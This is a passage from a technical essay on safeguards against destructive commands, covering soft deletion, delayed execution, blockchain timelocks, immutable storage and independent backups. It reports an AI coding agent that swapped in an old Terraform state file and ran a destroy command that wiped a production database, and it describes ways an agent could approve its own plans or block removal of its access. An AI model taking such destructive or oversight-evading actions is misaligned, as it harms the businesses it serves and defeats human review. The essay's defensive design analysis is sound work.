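Soft deletion, as AIP-164 defines it, changes only the delete call. If an agent blanks every field of a customer record, that counts as an update, so the service doesn't mark the record as deleted or keep a copy of the old values. Google Cloud's storage also protects overwritten data, because it treats an overwritten object as deleted and keeps the earlier contents, but it does not protect the separate parts of certain large uploads.

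A provider's soft deletion also covers only the objects that the provider manages, so Railway's window doesn't apply to damage inside a database. A Railway user, docrocket-mad (2026), reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a command that removes a whole group of database tables had deleted a business's bookings, customers and financial records. The user asked Railway for the kind of backup that had saved PocketOS, but was told that the command had been a valid operation by the customer. Soft deletion helps against such a command only if the database or the application keeps deleted rows itself.

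Deleting the container around the protected data can defeat soft deletion. On Google Cloud, buckets belong to a project, and soft deletion can't restore a deleted project's buckets or objects. The project has its own grace period of 30 days, during which customers can stop the deletion, according to Google Cloud's *User data deletion*. After that, the project and everything in it are gone. The storage documentation still recommends either placing a lien on the project, which blocks its deletion, or keeping a copy of important data in a different project.

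Some interfaces bypass soft deletion because they predate it, as Railway's API did before April 2026. Others bypass it by design, as Atlassian, which sells software for planning and documenting work, discovered in April 2022. Its engineers meant to remove an obsolete app from customers' sites, but one team gave another the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app (Atlassian, 2022). The deletion API accepted either kind without warning, and a script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

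The engineers ran the script in its permanent deletion mode, though it could have marked the sites for deletion instead. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* quotes the company's technology chief, Sri Viswanath, as explaining that the marking mode was used in daily work and the permanent mode existed for legal compliance.

Atlassian had good backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited up to 14 days for their sites to be restored. The company knew how to restore one site, but its databases held many customers' data together, and it had no automatic way to restore hundreds of sites without disturbing other customers. The deletion had also removed customers' contact details and the site addresses they needed to file a support request. With soft deletion, the data and its connections would have stayed in place, and most of the reconstruction would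 have been unnecessary.

Atlassian's first resolution after the outage was to make soft deletion universal. That November, it described a control under development that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, giving the site's administrators time to ask for it back. It had also reduced the number of internal services that could delete anything.

No agent took part in the outage, but an agent could easily repeat it, because a tool that offers both recoverable and permanent deletion lets the caller choose permanent deletion by mistake. Google Cloud Storage removes that choice by preventing anyone from purging a soft-deleted object early. A caller who can edit a bucket's settings can still turn off soft deletion, wait up to 30 seconds for the change to take effect, and then permanently delete the objects. That takes two actions instead of one, so the permission to change the retention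 period needs as much protection as the permission to purge.

### Costs to the database and the storage bill

Many programmers dislike soft deletion because it complicates the rest of an application. In *The hard truth about soft deletion*, an article for the software consultancy thoughtbot, Hall points out that every query has to exclude deleted rows if they stay in the table. Libraries can do this automatically, but a developer who writes a query by hand, or reads the database from another program, has to remember to do it. An AI agent that writes its own queries could also leave out this step and count deleted customers as current ones.

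Soft deletion can also conflict with uniqueness rules. If a database allows only one account per email address, a deleted account whose row remains in the database prevents the same person from signing up again. The usual remedy is a partial index, which applies the rule only to rows not marked as deleted and also keeps searches fast. Restoring the old account may then cause a conflict if a newer account uses the same address.

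Hall's most serious warning is about dependent records. If a customer's row supports soft deletion but the customer's orders do not, deleting the customer can hide the row and destroy the orders, so the deletion looks recoverable when much of it isn't.

Facebook's DELF addresses part of this objection by moving deleted records from the live database to a separate log, where ordinary queries don't reach them. Conflicts can still arise at restoration, so DELF doesn't restore an account if another user has since claimed its phone number. Hall suggests that regular backups may be enough for companies worried about losing data. That may be true for a small database that someone can restore quickly, but when many customers share the same storage, recovery can take two weeks, as it did at Atlassian.

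Storage is a smaller concern for most data. Google Cloud calculates the added cost from the length of the window, the amount deleted and the price. In its example, a customer deletes 100,000 GB over a year and pays $0.02 per GB per month. With an average month of 30.4375 days, a seven-day window costs:

**7 ÷ 30.4375 × 100,000 × $0.02 = $459.96**

If the customer's ordinary storage over the year comes to 1,000,000 GB-months, soft deletion adds about 2% to the bill. A 90-day window would add about 30% by the same formula.

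Soft deletion is unreasonably expensive for temporary files. If a program deletes each file after one day, a seven-day retention window means paying for eight days of storage instead of one. Google Cloud recommends putting such files in a separate bucket with soft deletion turned off. That works as long as nobody later stores anything valuable there.

### The duty to erase personal data

European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and requires organizations to act "without undue delay". A soft-deleted record still exists, so keeping it for a long time can conflict with this duty. This conflict explains why companies build permanent-deletion modes like the one Atlassian's engineers ran by mistake.

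*Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, covers how organizations handle requests to erase personal data. It draws on investigations by 32 regulators and answers from 764 organizations. Half of the responding regulators raised concerns about backups. Many organizations had no procedure for handling erasure requests in backups and waited for old copies to expire or be overwritten.

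The EDPB does not require organizations to edit every backup at once, recognizing that backups also protect personal data, for example against ransomware, and that changing them is sometimes inadvisable. In that case, an organization should keep a record of erasure requests and reapply them to any system it restores. Otherwise, the restoration would bring back data that people had asked to have erased. If an AI agent runs restorations, reapplying these requests has to be part of the procedure.

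The EDPB favorably describes some practices that resemble soft deletion. One organization uses a tool that gathers a person's data from all its systems when the retention period ends, moves it where employees can't reach it, and erases it a month later. A short, documented window with restricted access therefore seems defensible, but how long it may last is unsettled. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

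Encryption can make deleted data unreadable when the window ends. Facebook's restoration logs sit in storage systems that make their own backups, which could have preserved deleted data past the 90-day limit. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues explain that the company encrypts the log entries, changes the key daily and keeps each key in memory for only 90 days. Once a key is gone, every copy of the entries it protected becomes unreadable. Deleting a key early by mistake would purge all of those entries at once, so a company that uses this method has to guard the permission to delete keys as closely as the permission to purge data.

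## Delayed execution: a wait between command and effect

Destroying an encryption key makes everything it protected permanently unreadable. Engineers usually safeguard such a step with delayed execution, in which a service accepts a command, holds it for a set time, and carries it out only if nobody has canceled it by then.

Soft deletion takes effect immediately but can be reversed. A delay leaves time to cancel a command before it takes effect, so it also works for actions that reach outside a company's own systems. A service can't soft-delete a payment that a supplier has received or an email that a customer has read, but it can hold payments and emails for an hour before sending them. A delay also helps against disclosure, which a saved copy can't repair, because a document waiting for publication is still private. The drawback is that correct commands are delayed as long as wrong ones.

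### The four parts of a delay

A pause protects nothing unless someone learns of the command and can stop it. A working delay has four parts:

- a queue that stores the exact command, so that the command people could inspect is the one that later runs
- a notice that reaches someone able to judge the command
- a right to cancel, held by someone other than the requester
- a clock that the requester cannot shorten

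Delayed execution requires that the caller cannot skip the wait. Railway's 48-hour window did not meet this requirement until late April 2026, because a caller could delete a volume immediately through the API. Someone other than the agent must also be able to cancel the command, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will see no reason to stop it.

### Waiting periods for encryption keys

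Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can't immediately delete an encryption key stored in its Key Management Service. They have to schedule the deletion and set a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), though the actual wait may be up to 24 hours longer. An authorized user can cancel the deletion until the wait ends.

The key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion but is not destroyed until later, so this design is partly a soft deletion. A program that needs the key gets an error, which is a better warning than an email because it comes from the system that the deletion would harm.

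Some uses of a key produce no such error during the wait. The service often uses the key to encrypt a second key, called a data key, which encrypts the data itself. A program that already holds the decrypted data key doesn't contact the service until it has to decrypt that key again, so a server that runs for months without restarting could work normally for all 30 days and fail afterward. An archive that someone opens once a year could also go unopened until after the wait ends. If the key is a public-private pair, people outside AWS can keep encrypting messages with the public key. They get no warning, AWS's alarms can't detect this use, and nobody can read those messages once the private key is gone.

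AWS logs both the scheduling and the deletion of a key, but the customer has to set up the alarm that reports attempts to use the key during the wait. According to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, the requester may choose any waiting period from 7 to 30 days, so an agent with permission to delete keys can pick the shortest. An administrator can prevent this by using a policy AWS provides to enforce a longer minimum.

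### Changes staged as a list

Terraform, a HashiCorp program, creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. It first draws up a plan listing every operation it would perform, then applies the plan if the user approves. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* describes a variant in which the user saves the plan to a file, inspects it, and has Terraform apply it later.

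Staged changes wait until somebody approves them, whereas an AWS key scheduled for deletion is deleted unless somebody cancels. Staging is therefore safer when nobody is watching. It resembles approving actions individually, but it lets the reviewer see the combined result of many changes before any of them takes effect.

The caller can skip Terraform's approval prompt, even for deletions, with the `-auto-approve` option. Terraform also skips the prompt when it is given a saved plan, because it treats passing the file as approval. An agent can therefore approve its own work by saving a plan and then applying it, so the review is a safeguard only if someone else controls the credential for applying the plan.

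In February 2026, the owner of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, had a Claude Code agent use Terraform to set up a second website on the same infrastructure. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by alexeyondata, recounts that the owner had changed computers and left behind the state file, Terraform's record of the resources it manages, so Terraform began to create everything anew. The owner stopped the run because the long list of new resources looked wrong, but Terraform had already created some of them.

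The agent began deleting the duplicates individually, then announced that it would run `terraform destroy` instead because that would be cleaner. The owner thought this was logical and let it proceed. But the agent had meanwhile unpacked an archive from the old computer and replaced the state file with an older one that listed the production systems. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automated snapshots. AWS staff found a snapshot that the owner couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

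The notice the owner received described the agent's intention but didn't list the resources the command would destroy. If it had listed the production database, the owner would probably have stopped the command, as they had stopped the earlier one after seeing an odd list. The owner now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command personally.

Railway's dashboard also stages changes. Railway's *Staged Changes* describes a list of old and new values from which the user can discard individual items before clicking "Deploy", although networking changes still take effect immediately. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review. PocketOS used a different agent, which called the API directly, so its operations were not staged.

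### Timelocks on blockchain contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. The ledger has no operator who could restore an earlier state on request, so developers put a delay, called a timelock, between the most powerful commands and their effects.

OpenZeppelin, which publishes ready-made contract code, divides the work between roles:

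1. A proposer schedules a command with a delay at least as long as the contract's minimum.
2. The timelock computes an identifier from the command's full content, so any alteration would produce a different identifier.
3. While the command waits, a canceller can remove it.
4. After the delay, an executor can run exactly that command.

The minimum delay can change only through the timelock itself, so anyone who wants a shorter delay has to wait out the current one first. Another OpenZeppelin timelock fixes the start and expiry of a command's execution period when the command is scheduled, so later changes to the settings don't affect a waiting command, and a forgotten one can't run months later.

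OpenZeppelin's standard code also gives every proposer the right to cancel. Its documentation warns that a proposer could then cancel the command meant to remove it, so an agent in that role could block the withdrawal of its own access. Maple's *Governor Timelock*, which documents a lending platform, recommends that one group propose and execute commands, while a separate security group can cancel proposals that don't change anyone's role.

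Compound, another lending platform, lets holders of its token vote on changes. A proposal goes through two days of review, three days of voting and two days in the timelock, so any change takes at least a week. A user who dislikes an approved change usually can't cancel it, because only the proposer can do so unless the proposer's voting power falls below a threshold. But the user can withdraw money before the change takes effect, and OpenZeppelin lists this chance to leave as one purpose of the minimum delay. Similarly, a company whose cloud database is awaiting deletion can copy the data elsewhere, even if it can't reach anyone with the right to cancel.

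The trading platform Drift had no timelock on its administrative commands when attackers gained control of it in April 2026, and the attackers took about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026).

### Bank holds on suspicious payments

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally require a British bank to deliver an electronic payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the business day after it receives the order. That speed helps fraudsters who trick people into sending them money. Since 30 October 2024, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have allowed the payer's bank to hold some payments for longer.

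By the end of the business day after it receives the order, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer led to the order. It may then hold the payment while it contacts the payer or another relevant party, but only until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. With no public holidays, a payment ordered on Monday would normally arrive by the end of Tuesday and could now be delayed until the end of Friday. The bank must also tell the payer by the end of Tuesday about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful.

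The rule covers sterling payments within the United Kingdom that the payer authorized and the recipient did not initiate. The bank has to cover any charges or interest the hold causes the customer, whether or not it finally makes the payment. This gives banks a reason to hold payments selectively.

Unlike a timelock, the hold begins only after somebody becomes suspicious. If an agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake, the bank has no grounds for suspicion, so a company that lets agents make payments needs its own waiting period.

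### Drafts and escrow

If an agent's credential lets it save drafts but not send them, a person can delete a wrong message before any outsider sees it. With scheduled sending, the message goes out after a set delay, such as an hour, unless someone removes it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's classification, the message becomes irreversible only on delivery. Web pages, press releases and software releases can be held as drafts in the same way. This protection fails if outsiders can already open the draft, for example through a shared link.

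Escrow similarly delays payments. An independent party holds the payer's money and releases it only when the conditions agreed by both sides are met. Suppose an agent orders £5,000 of parts from the wrong supplier. If it pays directly, the company depends on the supplier's willingness to refund the money. If the money is in escrow until the company confirms delivery, the company can refuse the order under the agreed terms and recover the £5,000, less any fee. The payment is then compensable, at a cost known in advance. But if the agent can also confirm delivery, it can release the money by itself.

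### How long the delay should be

A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose the notice has gone out and someone will notice the problem after *m* hours on average, with the same chance in every hour, however many have passed. In a short interval *t*, the chance that nobody notices is 1 − *t*/*m*. A delay of *D* hours contains *D*/*t* such intervals, so the chance that nobody notices in any of them is (1 − *t*/*m*) raised to the power *D*/*t*. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches:

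**missed share = e^(−D/m)**

Here *e* is about 2.718. With a 48-hour delay and a mean of 6 hours, the exponent is −8 and about 0.03% of harmful commands get through. If the mean is 48 hours, the exponent is −1 and 37% get through.

| Mean time to notice | 48-hour delay | 7-day delay | 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.03% missed | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 24 hours | 14% | 0.09% | Under 0.001% |
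| 48 hours | 37% | 3% | Under 0.001% |
| 7 days | 75% | 37% | 1.4% |

To catch at least 99% of bad commands, a delay has to last about 4.6 times the mean time people take to notice one. That is about 28 hours if they take 6 hours on average, and more than nine days if they take 48. Helping people notice sooner is therefore usually more worthwhile than lengthening the delay, and it doesn't hold up correct commands.

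After a problem is noticed, someone still has to decide to cancel the action and then cancel it. If that takes *c* hours, *D* − *c* replaces *D* in the formula. With a 48-hour delay, a mean of 48 hours to notice the problem and 12 hours to reach the right person, the missed share rises from 37% to 47%.

Unread notices do more damage. If nobody ever reads a share *u* of them, the formula becomes:

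**missed share = u + (1 − u) × e^(−D/m)**

If one notice in ten is never read and reviewers take 6 hours on average to respond to the others, they will miss just over 10% of harmful commands with a 48-hour delay. Extending the delay to a month barely changes that. If nobody reads any notices, every harmful command takes effect, and the delay only postpones the damage.

The assumption of an equal chance in every hour is also wrong for most offices. If staff don't read notices at weekends, a 48-hour delay that starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday gives no protection. The British payment rules avoid this by counting business days.

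Measured detection times come mostly from neighboring fields. Attackers sometimes slip malicious code into new versions of published software packages, so some programmers wait a few days after a version's release before installing it. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten such attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked them. Fitting the model to the 20% that such a wait would have missed gives a mean window of about 4.3 days, which implies that a 48-hour wait would have missed about 63%. Ten selected attacks can't support a precise estimate. Many outsiders also examine public packages, whereas only a company's own staff may see a command in its private queue.

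Detection can take much longer when no notice goes out. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security company's investigations, reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In the model, with a median of 14 days, a 48-hour delay would miss about 91% of cases. In nearly half of the investigations, the organization first heard of the intrusion from someone else, in 14% of cases from the attacker. Intruders try to stay hidden, so these figures are a poor guide to a queue that emails its administrators, but they do suggest the risk of sending notices to a log that nobody reads.

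### Slow work, ignored alerts and emergency routes

Delays slow down legitimate work, which agents are often used to speed up. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a waiting period delays urgent fixes as well as attacks, and does little against malicious code that outlasts it. Sonatype has a commercial interest here because it sells a product that screens packages, but both points are correct, and the second is consistent with the model.

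The usual reply is to delay only the kinds of action that need it. Abdelwahab advises developers to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Hyperlane's *Govern with Timelocks*, a guide for operators of links between blockchains, recommends timelocks for actions that are important but rarely urgent. *ERC-8306*, a 2026 proposal for Ethereum contracts, would set a separate delay for each role, for example 24 hours for creating new tokens and 48 hours for replacing a contract's code. If irreversible calls are as rare as in Anthropic's sample, where they made up 0.8%, most of an agent's work would continue without a pause. But those calls include emails to customers, and holding every reply for two days would make a support agent useless. For such messages, a delay of a few minutes may be the longest that is practical.

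Software also has to notify an agent that its command is waiting. Otherwise, the agent may mistake the delay for a failure and repeat the request or look for another way to do the same thing. Under *ERC-8306*, scheduling an identical command again restarts the wait, so if an agent repeated a command with a 48-hour delay every day, the command would never execute.

People stop reading alerts when most of them report nothing wrong. An agent can make this worse by working fast, since a hundred scheduled deletions in an afternoon produce a hundred notices. *ERC-8306* describes how an attacker could deliberately flood the queue to hide one harmful command, and suggests limiting how many commands an account may have pending. Another remedy is to send an alert only when there is evidence of a mistake, as AWS's optional alarm does when a program tries to use a key that is awaiting deletion.

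Emergencies are the hardest problem for delayed execution. If a contract has a serious flaw, two days may be too long to wait for the repair, so operators want a way around the delay. An attacker or a mistaken agent could use it too. For key deletion, AWS delays only the irreversible step. Deleting a key takes at least seven days, but anyone worried about a key can disable it immediately and enable it again later.

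Compound's emergency route is similarly narrow. A group called the Pause Guardian can switch off four functions, including borrowing and transfers, but can't switch them back on or stop users from withdrawing money or repaying loans. Someone who misused this power could interrupt the service but not empty the accounts. The right to cancel also needs care, because someone who cancels every command can halt legitimate work.

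For the initial set-up, OpenZeppelin's code allows an optional administrator who isn't subject to the delay. Its documentation advises giving up that role afterward, because anyone who obtained the administrator's credential could skip the wait. The sample code in *ERC-8306* has a similar weakness. A role's administrator can change the delay immediately, and a delay of zero switches off the check even for commands already waiting, so a thief with the administrator's key could act at once.

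## Immutable storage: copies nobody can alter before a set date

A delay doesn't protect data if an administrator can set it to zero. Immutable storage prevents this. When a program saves a copy, the storage service attaches a date to it and refuses every request to change or delete the copy before that date, no matter who sends the request.

Engineers also call immutable storage write-once-read-many (WORM) storage. A recordable CD is physically immutable because the laser permanently alters the disc. A cloud service stores data on rewritable disks and relies on a rule in the provider's software to prevent changes, so broader exceptions to that rule mean weaker protection.

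### How a cloud service locks a file

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files as objects in buckets. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes an optional lock that works as follows:

1. The customer turns on versioning, so that S3 keeps the old contents as a separate version whenever someone overwrites an object.
2. When a program uploads an object, S3 records a retain-until date on that version. The upload can name the date, or S3 can add the bucket's default period to the time of creation.
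3. Until that date, S3 answers any request to delete that version with an "access denied" error.
4. A user with permission to set retention can move the date later. In the stricter of the service's two modes, nobody can move it earlier.
5. After the date the lock ends, and the version stays until someone deletes it.

The lock covers one version of a file, not the file's name. Suppose a file is 15 days into a 30-day lock when an agent uploads a new version under the same name with a 60-day lock. The upload succeeds and the new version is locked for 60 days, but the old version can still be deleted after its remaining 15 days.

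A lock doesn't prevent an outage. If an agent sends an ordinary delete request, without naming a version, S3 reports success and places a "delete marker" on top of the object. Programs that look for the file no longer find it, although the locked version still exists.

Users can extend a lock, so a company that discovers a loss on day 28 of 30 can keep the old copy for longer. Google Cloud's soft deletion doesn't allow this for objects already deleted. With locks, however, a retention period specified in an upload overrides the bucket's default, so a program with permission to set retention could lock a backup for one day instead of 30. An administrator can prevent this with a bucket policy that sets a minimum retention period.

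A fixed date suits backups, which lose value as they age, but it suits live documents less well, because a contract uploaded in January with a 30-day lock has no protection in March. For such files, S3 offers an "event hold", which moves the retain-until date forward every day so that it stays a set period ahead. If that period is 30 days and someone releases the hold on 1 March, the file remains locked until 31 March. Releasing the hold therefore allows deletion only after a delay, and shortening the period doesn't bring the date closer.

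### Locks with and without an override

Object Lock has two modes. In *governance mode*, a user with a special bypass permission can delete a locked version or change its lock if the request includes a header, a short line of text stating that the caller means to bypass the lock. The header adds little protection. AWS notes that its web console includes it by default, so an administrator who deletes files there may override the lock without noticing, and an agent with the administrator's credential can write the header itself.

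In *compliance mode*, no user can delete the version, shorten its retention or switch it to the weaker mode, not even the root user (the login that owns the account). The only way to destroy the data early is to delete the account.

A *legal hold* blocks deletion until someone removes it, and it works independently of any retention period. Companies use it when they don't know how long they will need the data, for example during an audit. Anyone with the relevant permission can remove a hold, so on its own it gives little protection against an agent that has that permission.

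AWS Backup, a separate service, stores scheduled backups in containers called vaults and can lock a whole vault in either mode. A compliance lock on a vault begins with a grace period of at least 72 hours, during which the customer can still change or remove the lock. After that, according to AWS, neither the customer nor AWS can alter the lock or delete the vault while it contains backups.

Two details of the vault lock can mislead people, or an agent that sets it up from a script. The command creates a governance lock unless it includes the length of the grace period, which makes it a compliance lock. The status field reads "Locked: true" even during the grace period, when someone could still remove the lock. A separate field gives the date the lock becomes permanent.

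The lock can also set a minimum and maximum retention period for the vault. If a company allows 7 to 30 days and its backup schedule sets retention at 35, every new backup fails. The limits don't apply to backups already in the vault, so one due to expire tomorrow still will.

### Weaker protections that look similar

Several common safeguards also make data hard to change, but each leaves somebody able to destroy it.

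| Protection | What it prevents | How someone can still destroy the data |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only permission | Changes by accounts limited to reading | An administrator grants one of them write access |
| Versioning | Loss of old contents through overwriting or an ordinary delete | A user deletes the old versions one by one |
| Append-only log | Edits to earlier entries by the programs that write to the log | Whoever runs the underlying storage deletes the log |
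| Governance lock | Deletion by most users | A user with the bypass permission deletes the data |
| Compliance lock | Deletion by any user before the date | Someone deletes the account |

Versioning is the easiest to overestimate. It protects against an agent that overwrites a file by mistake, but an agent told to reduce the storage bill might well delete thousands of old versions as waste. Some append-only logs link each entry to the previous one mathematically, which helps an auditor detect tampering but doesn't restore missing entries.

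### What the lock guarantees

As long as the account exists, a compliance lock guarantees that the service will not carry out a customer's request to delete or change the stored bits before the set date, but that guarantee alone is usually not enough for recovery.

A locked backup may contain data that was already wrong when it was saved. If an agent blanks a customer table on Monday afternoon, Monday night's backup will contain the blanks. The company will need Sunday's copy, so the retention period has to be longer than the time people take to notice the damage.

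The lock on a backup doesn't cover its encryption key. If someone schedules the key for deletion, the data may become unreadable after the seven days that AWS makes them wait, even if the backup is locked for seven years.

Closing the account defeats the lock more slowly. AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days and keeps its backups. If the customer doesn't reopen the account in that time, AWS deletes the vault's contents even if the vault is locked.

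Restoring from a backup can be slow or temporarily impossible even when the backup is intact. A backup of a virtual server on AWS includes a machine image, and a user who disables that image blocks restoration until someone enables it again. In one ransomware case that Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders deleted the settings that linked a company's virtual machines to its backup system. The backups were on immutable storage and survived, but staff could no longer reach them through the backup software. They had to work with the software's vendor at length before recovery could begin.

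A lock does not keep data secret. AWS's vault lock, for example, does not stop a user from sharing certain disk snapshots through another AWS service. An agent with permission to do this could disclose a backup it cannot delete. Administrators have to block sharing with a separate policy.

### Evidence from ransomware

The best evidence on deliberate attempts to destroy backups comes from attacks with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand money for the key. A victim with good backups has less reason to pay, so intruders often try to destroy the backups first.

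Adam's *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* analyzes a survey of 2,974 IT and security staff whose organizations had suffered a ransomware attack in the year to early 2024. Attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94% of cases, and 57% of those attempts succeeded, so about 54% of all victims had their backups compromised. The success rate of attempts ranged from 30% in technology and telecoms to 79% in energy and utilities.

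| Outcome | Backups compromised | Backups intact |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers encrypted data | 85% | 52% |
| Victim paid to recover encrypted data | 67% | 36% |
| Median recovery cost | $3 million | $375,000 |
| Full recovery within a week | 26% | 46% |

The cost gap is an upper limit on what better backup protection would save. Adam acknowledges that organizations with poorly protected backups may have weaker defenses in general, which would make their recovery more expensive anyway.

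A more recent survey found a similar rate of attack but a lower rate of damage. The backup company Veeam surveyed 1,300 organizations for *From Risk to Resilience* (2025). Computer Weekly reports that 89% of attacks targeted backup repositories, and that in those attacks the attackers changed or deleted a third of the repositories. The two damage rates aren't directly comparable, since Adam counts attempts and Veeam counts repositories.

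Both surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Sophos, which commissioned the survey that Adam analyzes, sells attack detection, and Veeam sells backup software. Victims also had to judge for themselves what the attackers had attempted. It seems safe to say that intruders usually target backups and often succeed, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Such sources can differ widely on how many victims recover their data from backups. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 66% of the 1,214 organizations whose data the attackers had encrypted used backups to recover it, up from 54% a year earlier. This is closer to a return to normal than to the "surge" Sophos calls it, since its reports for 2022 to 2024 gave 73%, 70% and 68%. While Sophos' figures fell over those three years, those of the security company Unit 42 rose. It found that only 11%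 of victims could restore from backup in 2022, 28% in 2023 and nearly half in 2024, as cited in *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026).

None of these figures isolates the effect of immutable storage. Veeam's 2026 survey, which comes closest, found that 40% of organizations with growing security budgets recovered fully, compared with 16% of the others, and the first group was also more likely to have invested in immutable storage, according to Al Bawaba. But growing budgets can also fund many other things that help recovery.

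In another intrusion that Mandiant investigated, attackers broke into the servers that managed a company's backups, decrypted the passwords stored there, and used them to delete millions of backup objects from cloud storage. Every request came with a valid credential, much as the agent's did at PocketOS. A compliance lock would have blocked the deletions, and a governance lock would have blocked them unless the stolen credentials included the bypass permission.

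Ransomware is a harder test of backups than most agent accidents, because intruders search for backups on purpose, while an agent that misunderstands a task is less likely to look for every copy. We therefore can't use the attack figures to estimate how often agents will destroy backups. But a lock that withstands an intruder with an administrator's password will also withstand an agent that found the same password in a file.

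### The NCSC's five principles

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance based on this experience in November 2024. Its *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* pairs each principle with a way an attacker could prevent recovery if it isn't followed.

| Principle | The attack it answers | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Backups resist destructive actions | Deleting, editing or overwriting backups | Refuse such requests, soft-delete by default, delay them and send an alert, or require authorization through a separate channel |
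| Nobody can deny the customer all access | Disabling or deleting every account that can reach the backups | Agree on a separate account, device or passphrase in advance |
| The customer can restore an older version if later ones are corrupt | Flooding the store with corrupted backups | Keep a version history, and test restoration regularly |
| Encryption keys are well protected | Deleting or changing the key | Manage keys carefully, and perhaps keep a master key on paper in a safe |
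| Significant changes trigger alerts | Preparing an attack unnoticed | Send alerts by routes that still work if the customer's own systems are compromised |

Immutable storage satisfies the first principle and contributes to the third. The other three principles concern ways to make an intact backup useless, or to go unnoticed while trying.

Under the third principle, NCSC advises keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number of them, which applies especially well to agents. Suppose a system keeps the latest 30 daily backups. An agent that thinks a backup has failed and repeats it 30 times in an hour would replace a month of good copies without sending a delete command. If the system instead kept each backup for 30 days, the extra copies would only take up space.

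The alerts should go out whether or not the attempt succeeds, because a burst of refused deletions shows that some program is trying to delete backups while they are still safe. NCSC also recommends alerts when backups stop or retention periods change. Either event would leave existing locked copies intact but could gradually leave the company without recent ones.

### Storage that nobody can free

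Locking data is itself irreversible. In compliance mode, an agent that enters a date too far in the future can leave the company paying for storage until that date or until it gives up the account. AWS sets a minimum retention period of one day for a locked object and no maximum.

Suppose an agent stores 100,000 GB of temporary files at $0.02 per GB per month and should lock them for 10 days. With an average month of 30.4375 days, storage for that time costs:

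**10 ÷ 30.4375 × 100,000 × $0.02 = $657**

If it enters 10 years by mistake, the cost is:

**120 × 100,000 × $0.02 = $240,000**

A vault can make a mistaken retention setting permanent. AWS warns that once the grace period ends, any backup with retention set to "Always" will stay in the vault forever.

A company can avoid these costs by denying the agent's credential permission to set retention, so that its uploads get the bucket's default period. It can also set a maximum retention period in the bucket's policy or the vault's lock, and test its settings in governance mode first, as AWS suggests. For ordinary backups, a compliance lock of a month or two limits both the bill and the consequences of an error. Longer locks make sense mainly for records a company must keep by law.

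A lock also preserves unwanted data. If a backup includes a password by mistake, the company can't remove it and has to change the password everywhere it is used. If a backup contains malicious software, restoring it can infect the repaired system again. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) therefore recommends an isolated environment for cleaning and checking restored systems before reconnecting them.

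Personal data is the most awkward case, because a person may have a legal right to erasure months before the lock expires. A short retention period reduces the conflict, and the company can reapply erasure requests after a restoration, as with any other backup. Destroying encryption keys, as Facebook does with its restoration logs, can also make one person's records unreadable in locked copies if each person's records have their own key. If the company uses this method, an agent that handles erasure requests should not be able to destroy keys on its own.

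## Independent backups: copies that do not fail together

A locked backup is lost if someone closes the account that holds it or destroys the key that decrypts it. The company then needs another copy that the same event didn't reach. Engineers use the term *failure domain* for everything that one cause can destroy together. Two copies are independent for a given cause if it can't destroy both. Copies on two disks in one building are independent for a disk failure but not for a fire, which can destroy both.

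### Seven failure domains

| Domain | A cause that can destroy everything in it | Where a copy would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Device | A disk fails | On another disk |
| Site | A data center burns or floods | In a distant building |
| Software | A bug in the file system corrupts what it stores | On storage that runs different software |
| Credential | Someone misuses a token that can delete every copy | Where that token doesn't work |
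| Account | The provider deletes or suspends the account | In a separate account |
| Provider | The company fails or locks customers out | With another company |
| Person | An administrator makes a mistake or acts in bad faith | Under someone else's control |

Moving a copy to another provider usually changes the device, site and account, but it may not change the credential domain. An AI agent's credential domain is often larger than people expect, because an agent on a developer's laptop can use any token it finds there. If the laptop holds tokens for two cloud companies, one agent can delete the backups at both by mistake, even if the backups are on different continents.

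The copying process can also connect two domains. If production uploads its own backups, it needs a credential for the backup store, and an agent working in production may find it. The backup store can instead log in to production and fetch the data, so production needs no credential for the store. But the store's credential then gives read access to everything in production, so anyone who stole it could leak the data. If uploading is more practical, the company can give production a credential that allows adding files but not deleting or overwriting them.

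Reliability engineers have studied such connections for decades, mainly in nuclear power and other industries where safety depends on duplicate equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, a property that several items share and that exposes them all to that cause. Its examples of coupling factors include the same software, staff, procedures and location. Mistaken commands are one root cause, and a better AI model may issue fewer of them. Separate credentials remove a coupling factor, so a mistaken command destroys less.

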